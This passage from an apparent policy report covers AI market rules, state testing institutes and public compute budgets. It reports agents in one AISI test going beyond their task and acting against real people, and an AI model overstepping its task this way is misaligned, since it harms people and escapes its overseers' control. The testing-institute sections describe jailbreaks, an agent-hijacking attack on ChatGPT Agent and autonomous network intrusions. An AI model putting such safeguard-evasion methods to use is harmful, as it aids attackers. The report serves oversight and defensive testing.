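To set a true pass mark, France would have to go through the European Commission. Article 9 lets the Commission adopt common specifications where existing standards are insufficient or public health requires them. Manufacturers must follow a specification or show that their own solution is at least as safe and effective. The rule would then apply to the whole EU market, which is much harder for a developer to abandon than France alone, but France would have to share control of the test with 26 other countries. The details may change, because the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation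 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and alter the list that connects product laws to the AI Act.

### China's tests before public release

China has the clearest example of a general market rule. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, February 2024) sets the standard for this assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies submit the assessment results when they file a service with the authorities.

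| What the company tests | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain prohibited or harmful content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

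An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks, such as discrimination, copyright infringement and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The company checks the answers by hand, with keywords and with a classification model, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable under each method. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

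Each company, not the state, builds the question bank for its own test. The company may also run the assessment itself, with at least three responsible people signing the report. Two companies can both report 92 per cent after using questions of very different difficulty, so the scores can't be used to compare models. A company also has an incentive to write easy questions, although it risks trouble if the authorities later find prohibited answers.

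A national standard followed on 1 November 2025, when the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect. It keeps the 90 per cent pass mark in its main text and gives the same question-bank sizes and refusal rates as before in an appendix "for reference". Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard's introduction describes it as support for the filing process, so companies have good reason to follow it. The Georgetown University centre that published the English translation considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

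The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Its main text doesn't require them to keep that bank separate from the one used to decide whether the model passes. In an ordinary benchmark, using the same questions for both would be contamination. Chinese regulators may not mind, because they care more about making models behave in a certain way than about measuring how well they do it. But a model improved using the test questions could still give a prohibited answer to a question that isn't in the test.

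These rules probably affect training, since a Chinese company can hardly reach the refusal rates without working on them. But they are little evidence of what a foreign developer would do for a middle power, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and companies such as Alibaba and Baidu can't easily give up their home market. The 2024 document also had a clause directing companies that build on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities. The model requirements in the 2025 standard do not include it.

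China's experience also supports the objection that access conditions protect domestic firms. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard, and the list of drafters includes no foreign developer. If Mistral helped to write the French medical test, American companies would have good reason to complain.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The US agency NIST handled a similar problem more openly. It has long tested face recognition software, partly with money from the Department of Homeland Security. The tests are free, voluntary and open to any company in the world. NIST sets no pass mark and recommends no product. It publishes the results by name so that police forces, visa offices and other buyers can compare products before buying.

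For the 2018 round, companies sent their programs to NIST, which ran them on its own computers. The main test used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, and the companies never saw the photographs.

In each search, the program must match a photograph to a different photograph of the same person in a database. NIST (2018) reported that 5 per cent of searches failed in 2010, 4 per cent in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. For a stricter comparison, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, exactly repeated a 2013 test on a database of 1.6 million people. The best program's failure rate fell from 4.1 to 0.23 per cent. When false matches were limited to one in every thousand searches for people not in the database, the rate fell from 9.7 to 1.6 per cent.

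Testing alone can't explain this improvement. Grother and colleagues attribute it to convolutional neural networks, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images. NIST was already testing developers between 2010 and 2013, before companies adopted these networks, but the leading developer reduced its failures by only about 30 per cent in that period and the other active ones by around 10 per cent. NIST's tests may have helped good methods spread through the industry, because every company could see how far behind it was. As with the first ARC test, though, the large gains came only after a new method appeared.

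The evidence that buyers can use such results is stronger. In the same scenario, error rates ranged from a few tenths of a per cent to more than 50 per cent, depending on the program. At least 28 developers had outperformed the best program of 2013, so an agency with a contract from that year was probably using outdated software. Grother and colleagues advised buyers to find out whether their software was older than the tested programs. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) similarly suggested that organisations might put their contracts out to tender again. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) announced that, from that autumn, NIST would update the results continuously as companies submitted new programs.

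The programs in the 2018 test were prototypes, so a buyer still had to check that the product on sale was the version tested. A medical access condition would need a similar check, because a developer can replace the model behind an online product overnight and the hospital may not notice. The contract could require the developer to announce each change and repeat the test before clinicians use the new version.

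NIST's results also show that a national agency can rank foreign companies fairly. The Japanese company NEC had the best program in 2013. In 2018 Microsoft led the basic search, but the Chinese company Yitu did best in the repeated test with the strict limit on false matches. Despite this result, the American government put Yitu on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang.

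### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can use benchmarks to decide which models need closer supervision. Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which can be judged with benchmarks and other technical methods. The Commission may classify a model this way by decision, and can also carry out its own evaluations. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark and evaluation results, along with the model's size, training data, compute and number of users. A model above a separate compute threshold is presumed to have systemic risk.

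The developer of such a model has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, but can still sell it. Under the French proposal, by contrast, a low score keeps a product off the market. Attaching extra duties to a high score could tempt a developer to make its model look weaker than it is. The temptation is limited because the developer also wants to show customers high scores, and outsiders can often run the tests themselves.

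The act names no benchmark and sets no score. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through further legislation, so a member state would have to persuade it to count a national test. Even then, a good result on French medicine would mainly show that a model was capable, and the resulting duties would concern its dangers, so the act would not make developers improve their models' French.

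### When a developer would comply

A developer faced with a test can adapt its product, stay out of the market or wait. A simple model says that it will adapt if

p × V > A + C

V is the developer's profit if it can sell the product, p is the chance that the product passes, and A is the cost of adapting and testing it. C is the expected cost of similar demands from other governments if the developer sets a precedent by agreeing to this one. All the numbers below are invented, and the profits cover three years.

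| | Large market | Small market | Ten small markets with one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if the product is on sale (V) | $180 million | $9 million | $90 million |
| Chance of passing (p) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected profit (p × V) | $144 million | $7.2 million | $72 million |
| Cost of adapting (A) | $25 million | $12 million | $39 million |
| Cost of the precedent (C) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
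| Net result of complying | **+$99 million** | **−$24.8 million** | **+$13 million** |

The developer has a strong reason to comply in the large market. In the small one it would stay away even without the risk of setting a precedent, because adapting alone costs more than the expected profit. The small country might change this by making its test cheaper to prepare for, for example by using an existing medical exam and publishing good practice material. If adapting cost $3 million, the developer would comply as long as it expected the precedent to cost less than $4.2 million.

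The third column assumes that ten small countries agree on one test with a common core. Adapting for the first country costs $12 million, and each of the others adds $3 million for its own language and guidelines. If the countries kept ten separate tests at $12 million each, adapting would cost $120 million and the developer would lose $68 million by complying. So besides buying together, the countries have to agree on most of the questions, which is easier for drug interactions than for medical law.

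Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, recommends pooled procurement for countries whose own demand is too small to interest suppliers. He thinks the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council could organise it, but notes that their members still mostly negotiate separately with the same suppliers. EU countries already pool money for supercomputers.

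Developers have both complied with European rules and withheld products because of them. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models for text and images from the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. Italy's demands were fairly easy to meet and applied to a finished product. Meta's decision shows that regulators can't count on compliance even in a market of about 450 million people, particularly when a company doesn't know in advance what they will ask for. A published test with a fixed pass mark would at least be more predictable.

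Waiting is often the developer's best choice. General progress raises scores on most tests, so the same product may need much less adaptation a year later. A small country with a strict rule might therefore get frontier models later than its neighbours. Meanwhile, its hospitals would use older software or none, and some doctors would consult an ordinary chatbot without telling anyone. The ministry can reduce this harm by announcing the pass mark a year or two ahead and asking only for a published score until then. It would also learn from those scores how many products were likely to fail.

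The government also has to calculate its own losses. Christoph defines leverage as what a government "can credibly demand because walking away would cost the other side more". If a health service has already rebuilt its work around one American product, the developer can assume that the minister won't ban it. A threat to ban the product would be more believable if the government had approved several suppliers. Christoph favours multi-vendor contracts for this reason, but only where the buyer has tested moving from one supplier to another. A pass mark that only one product can reach would make the threat less believable and let the winner raise its price.

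Leverage can also weaken with use. Christoph gives the example of Japan, which in 2019 restricted exports of photoresists (chemicals that chipmakers need) and two other materials to South Korea. South Korean companies found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Similarly, AI developers could get around a French medical test by removing the word "clinical" from their advertising and selling hospitals a general assistant. A procurement rule is harder to avoid this way, because the hospital can ask for the score however the company describes its product.

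If a foreign developer leaves, a local company may take its place with an open-weight model trained further on local cases. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such adaptation costs single-digit millions of dollars, so the company might be able to serve a market that was too small for OpenAI. Patients could benefit, but the country would have created a protected domestic product without gaining any influence over frontier models. To show that the test had a medical purpose, the ministry could publish its marking criteria, make the guidelines behind the questions freely available and hold domestic products to the same pass mark.

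None of this would prevent trade retaliation, which the model leaves out because it would hurt the country, not the developer. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A medical test is easier to defend than a tax aimed mostly at American companies, and a condition in hospital tenders is less provocative than a sales ban. But for an American developer, asking Washington for help may be cheaper than spending $25 million on French medicine. Negotiating as a bloc would help too, since it is easier to impose a tariff on one country's cars or timber than to start a dispute with a whole region. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so on its own it has less bargaining power than the size of its AI market suggests.

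## State institutes that test frontier models

Britain doesn't require frontier models to pass a test, so a developer that refused government testing could still sell to British customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless let the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science ministry, examine many of their models before release. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. These institutes mostly test for dangers, such as help with hacking or chemical weapons. They can give a government some influence over how safe a model is, but they won't improve its performance on ordinary tasks such as reading Thai case notes.

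### Influence without a pass mark

An institute first needs access to an unreleased model. The developer may supply a version without safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests) so that testers can measure what the model can do. The testers also look for wording that gets around the safeguards in the ordinary version.

The testers send their findings to the developer, often with the exact messages that got past the model's safeguards. The developer changes a filter or retrains the model, and the testers try again. A private report can lead to a repair within days, though outsiders may never hear about it. Benchmarks can take years to affect training because they do so through advertising and competition.

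If the institute publishes its results, others can act on them too. For example, a security agency can change its advice, or a bank can postpone a purchase. Developers also benefit, because customers have more reason to believe a government's test than a launch announcement. State testers may also know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company can't legally find out.

None of this lets an institute stop a launch. Testers who consider a risk unacceptable can publish their findings or warn ministers if the developer disagrees, but someone else would have to block the release.

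### The British and American testing bodies

AISI dates from November 2023. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives, which would make it roughly $80 million. AISI has said it employs more than 100 technical staff. It pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well.

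AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for tackling them (including any tools the model may use) and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the model and records every step, so another institute can repeat the test on a different model or check whether a high score came from cheating. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it. A middle power can therefore use Britain's software and spend its money on testers who know its language and power grid.

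The American institute is part of NIST, the standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

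The centre can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's agreement, since it can download them. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but his department also promotes American technology abroad, so a buyer in Indonesia or Brazil would be wise to repeat the test.

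The centre has since become much less visible. According to an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and lost him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

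### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Many tests of hacking ability are short puzzles that need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles in April 2026. No model had solved any of them a year earlier. But a real intruder has to link dozens of actions across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones.

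To measure this, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total, so the average for the seven failures was

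(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 18

A typical failed attempt therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 had. The big change was that some attempts now completed the task.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker needs only one success. At a true rate of 30 per cent, an attacker making five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In a real company, an early failure might alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

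Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's description of the test network as small and weakly defended, which made the attack easier than many real ones. However, The Decoder noted that results were still improving at the token limit, so a higher limit might have produced more successes.

Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which sceptics suspected was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. AISI's test gave the public a measurement from a source other than Anthropic, though it could not settle how much harm Mythos Preview would do in the world.

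British and American evaluators later used a 32-step attack to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6. AISI also went on building harder simulations:

| Simulation | Target | First models to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
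| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Every completed run |

Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement alone is weak evidence of progress, because if both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The first solution of Cooling Tower is better evidence, because the earlier version had never solved it.

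Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI expected it to last much longer than it did. AISI asked the models to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network, and gave them no further guidance. The models devised experiments to test their ideas about the defences and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

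AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the network. A fault in the network's router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is still a large advance on April's, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could get past a good security team.

### What the tests have changed

The best evidence concerns safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that diverted the agent from its task could take control of the computers the agent was using in that session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

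OpenAI also gave AISI unusually deep access to its defences against biological misuse, including versions of the model that didn't refuse requests and the private reasoning of its safety monitor. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to technical fixes. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way round its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response.

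These accounts come from the developers, who like to appear cooperative. But the accounts describe particular faults that the companies could have kept quiet about, and the repairs followed directly from the reports, so we can be fairly confident that the tests led to these repairs. It is harder to know whether the companies' own staff would have found the same flaws a month later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing the annual report of the ministry that runs it. We can't tell from that figure how serious the flaws were or how many the developers repaired.

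The effect on policy is less clear. AISI showed the Zero Energy results to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. AISI published the results a day after his speech. But an AI-assisted attack had disabled many of Britain's online benefit services the previous week, which gave him a strong reason to speak even without the results.

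The link to official security advice is more direct. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited the test when he urged organisations to review their defences. The agency warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The test made the advice more urgent, though Haigh admitted that the measures he recommended were not new.

These accounts describe repairs and warnings, but no release that was delayed because of a state test. A developer's launch date is probably much harder to influence than the design of a filter, because the developer can lose customers if it delays.

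### Who can demand access

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers and, as it found in September 2026, of the American government.

That month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico revealed the request, and Mint summarised its report in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that only certain American organisations could use it.

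LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain regained access after 17 days, once its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied Washington. Britain has a close intelligence relationship with the United States and the best-funded institute of this kind, so a newer institute in India or Canada might have waited longer.

| Arrangement | Basis for access in late 2026 | If a developer refuses |
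|---|---|---|
| British testing | Voluntary cooperation | No legal penalty |
| American testing | Agreements and a voluntary framework | No legal penalty, though Washington has other means of pressure |
| European Commission evaluation | EU AI Act | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Embedded outside evaluators | The developer's own promise | Damage to its reputation |

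The American framework resulted from the June 2026 executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the text or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine for refusing access would be €1.5 billion.

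But the act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model goes on sale, so an evaluation may come after millions of people have started using it. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024. France can influence how the Commission uses these powers, unlike Japan and Canada, which might still benefit if a developer fixed the model worldwide.

Developers have also promised to give outsiders more access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and follow its models over time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could find problems while a model is still in training, when the developer can change the model itself as well as its filters. But the developer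 can limit what evaluators see or end the arrangement, and it may control what they publish, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding" but which is also voluntary.

American policy has moved a little further since October. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to check companies' safety claims itself. The task force has also said that companies have a duty to report incidents, but its announcement includes no enforcement method or penalties, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Even if the duty became enforceable,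 officials would learn about failures after they happened and would not get a model to test in advance.

### Whether tests speed up dangerous abilities

Critics of public tests for dangerous capabilities worry that developers will train their models to do well on them. Governments want this response when they publish a Thai medical benchmark, but not when the test measures hacking. If an institute announces that no model can break into a certain kind of network, the first company whose model does so gets attention and perhaps customers. The worry is reasonable, since OpenAI already put a perfect cybersecurity score near the start of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

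The AISI results don't show that this has happened. Both successful models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, so publicity about that simulation can't have shaped their training. Earlier tests might have encouraged developers to practise on similar networks. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models better at programming and at long, independent work, which hacking also requires, so publicity from AISI probably adds little incentive. Nobody has measured how quickly the models would have improved without that publicity.

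The objection also applies less to tests of safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse more requests for help with nerve agents, the institute has achieved its purpose. Institutes can therefore publish safeguard scores more freely than detailed measurements of ability, as long as they wait until the developer has fixed any weakness an attacker could use.

For tests of ability, supporters reply that the institute can keep the questions private. DualChem, which the American centre developed with Scale AI, is a held-out test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might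 be dangerous. That finding gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, and outsiders can learn about the problem without seeing any chemical recipes.

Keeping questions private reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because developers can still practise on similar questions and a published score gives them a target. An institute could also withhold exact scores and tell the public only that a model had passed some level of concern. Tests can also do harm directly. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one test went beyond their task and acted against real people. By 1 October it had resumed most of its work with tighter controls.

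Secrecy makes it harder for the public to trust the results. AISI disclosed the router fault in Zero Energy, so readers could allow for it. If it had published only the success rate, readers would have overestimated what the models achieved. Errors may also remain in secret tests for longer, as they did in FrontierMath.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials recently asked staff at the American centre to report to them informally. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders have little way to tell which is happening.

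An institute could keep its questions secret and still let others check its work. It could publish its methods, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and let a foreign institute rerun the test under a confidentiality agreement. Inspect would make the rerun fairly easy, because both institutes could use the same software and compare the full record of each attempt. The second institute would also need access to the model, which developers still provide voluntarily in Britain and the United States.

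## Public compute: what it buys and who can use it

A testing institute needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, but a public supercomputer belongs to the government that paid for it and keeps running even if a foreign AI company withdraws its services. The influence this gives a country depends on the size of the machine, who may use it and where the chips come from.

### What Isambard-AI could train

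Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, is Britain's largest public machine for AI. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, describe a system of 5,448 Nvidia chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, the whole machine delivers in 90 days

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

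where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The largest published estimate for a single model is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Isambard-AI would need almost thirty periods of 90 days to do as much, or a little over seven years. Its builders expect to run it for five or six. Newer frontier models may have used more compute, but developers rarely publish the figure.

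The speed of the chips is the input most open to dispute. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the whole machine's speed at more than 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, nearly four times the figure used here. Their figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and it matches Nvidia's peak rating for networks in which half the weights are zero, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this skipping. Even if training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, Grok 4 would still take more than three and a half years to train.

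Counting chip-hours instead gives an estimate of just over five years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia processors that Isambard-AI's chips also contain, and Isambard-AI has about 47.7 million chip-hours a year. This estimate is lower than the first because Epoch AI's figures for total operations and chip-hours imply that xAI's chips achieved about 56 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, not 40. Epoch AI warns that both figures rest on vague public statements by xAI. Together, the two methods give a fair range of five to seven years.

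Isambard-AI could still train a respectable model if its other users stopped work during the run. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024, took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly less than the machine could perform in 90 days. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 33 days.

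A developer also needs far more compute than its final training run uses, because it has to try out ideas first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs. It estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Those figures are 71 and 320 times Isambard-AI's chip count.

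In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) promised a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national scheme that includes Isambard-AI. A machine twenty times as powerful as Isambard-AI could repeat Grok 4's training in about four and a half months. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even if that compute only doubled each year from 2025 to 2030, it would grow 32-fold, and Britain would be further behind than it is now.

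### What governments have promised

Announcements about compute often combine new public money, old public money and private pledges. The table separates them as far as possible, using the governments' own documents.

| Programme | Public money | Private money or donations | Who holds the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI Hardware Plan (June 2026) | £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030 | Other investors in a chip fund | Public research system |
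| Britain, Treasury package (October 2026) | Over £600 million, with no new computing capacity | Up to £200 million in model credits | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the credits |
| EU, InvestAI (February 2025) | Target of €50 billion | €150 billion in pledges | Public centres and mixed consortia |
| Canada, Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (December 2024) | Up to C$2 billion over five years | Companies' share of projects | Public centres and commercial data centres |
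| India, IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | About ₹10,372 crore over five years, 44 per cent of it for compute | Suppliers' own spending on chips | Private suppliers |
| US, National AI Research Resource pilot (January 2024) | Mostly existing agency budgets | Donated computing time and software | Agencies, universities and companies |

The money in the British plan is easy to count twice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* allots £750 million to the new AI supercomputer and also mentions a £750 million machine in Edinburgh that is not part of the plan. In April, Narayan had already promised up to £2 billion for public compute until 2030, covering Edinburgh and the expansion of AIRR. The department calls the £400 million for chips a significant increase on earlier plans, which suggests part of the money was not new. The plan's £1.1 billion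 also includes up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a private investment fund, £120 million for chip development and £45 million for skills.

The October package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes hardly any money for hardware. Most of the money goes to security, including £120 million for AISI and £165 million for defence against biological threats. The item closest to compute is £18 million for a chip design academy. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for a biosecurity laboratory, which can use them only as long as the two companies and the American government allow it.

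Europe has announced the largest programme. The European Commission said InvestAI would mobilise €200 billion, but companies and investors had pledged three-quarters of that, and the Commission said its own first contributions would come from existing programmes. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU budget can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating member states must contribute at least as much as the EU does. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU paid its maximum share and member states paid the same amount, private investors would still have to find €2.64 billion. Those investors will want paying customers, so a ministry or university may not get much free computing time.

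Europe also has a sizeable working machine, Germany's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. The EU and German governments paid for it jointly. JUPITER could do 90 days of Isambard-AI's work in about three weeks.

Canada split its C$2 billion three ways: up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion for public machines and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. In one of the first awards, the government promised the Canadian developer Cohere up to C$240 million for time in an Ontario data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. The November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already set aside.

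In the United States, an official task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource for academics. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024 with help from other agencies. Although the country has most of the world's AI compute, the pilot relied partly on donations from companies to give universities access to some of it. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

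### India's missing rupees

Critics say India's programme has spent far less than planned, and the government's budget papers support this for the first two financial years. Ministers set aside ₹551.75 crore for 2024–25 (a crore is ten million) and later cut the estimate to ₹173 crore. For 2025–26 they cut it from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. The revised total of ₹973 crore is about 38 per cent of the amount originally budgeted. Revised estimates are forecasts that officials make before the year ends, so the audited figures may differ somewhat.

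India spent little even though private suppliers had offered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, well above the government's target of 10,000. The subsidised price was about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. The state pays part of the bill when an approved user rents chips, instead of buying them itself, so its costs rise only with use. Low prices, slow approvals and weak demand may therefore each explain some of the shortfall in spending. Neither the budget papers nor the number of available chips shows how much each contributed.

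Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer one reason why chips alone may produce little. The two consultants, who work for Accenture, model a country's control over its own AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is direct spending on models and a is how efficiently the country turns it into results. D and C are the country's capacities in data and compute, also from 0 to 1, and θ measures how strongly the two reinforce each other. A country with plenty of chips and little usable data (C = 0.9, D = 0.2) gets 0.18θ from the last term. One with 0.55 of each gets about 0.30θ, although its capacities add up to the same total. The multiplication is an assumption, so the model can't prove that India should have spent more on data. But the formula roughly describes the position of a Hindi speech project with a thousand chips and no recordings.

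### Who receives computing time

British researchers pay nothing to use Isambard-AI, but they have to apply. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. Newcomers can ask for up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, and small and medium-sized companies can ask for up to 20,000. Larger projects can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours over six or twelve months.

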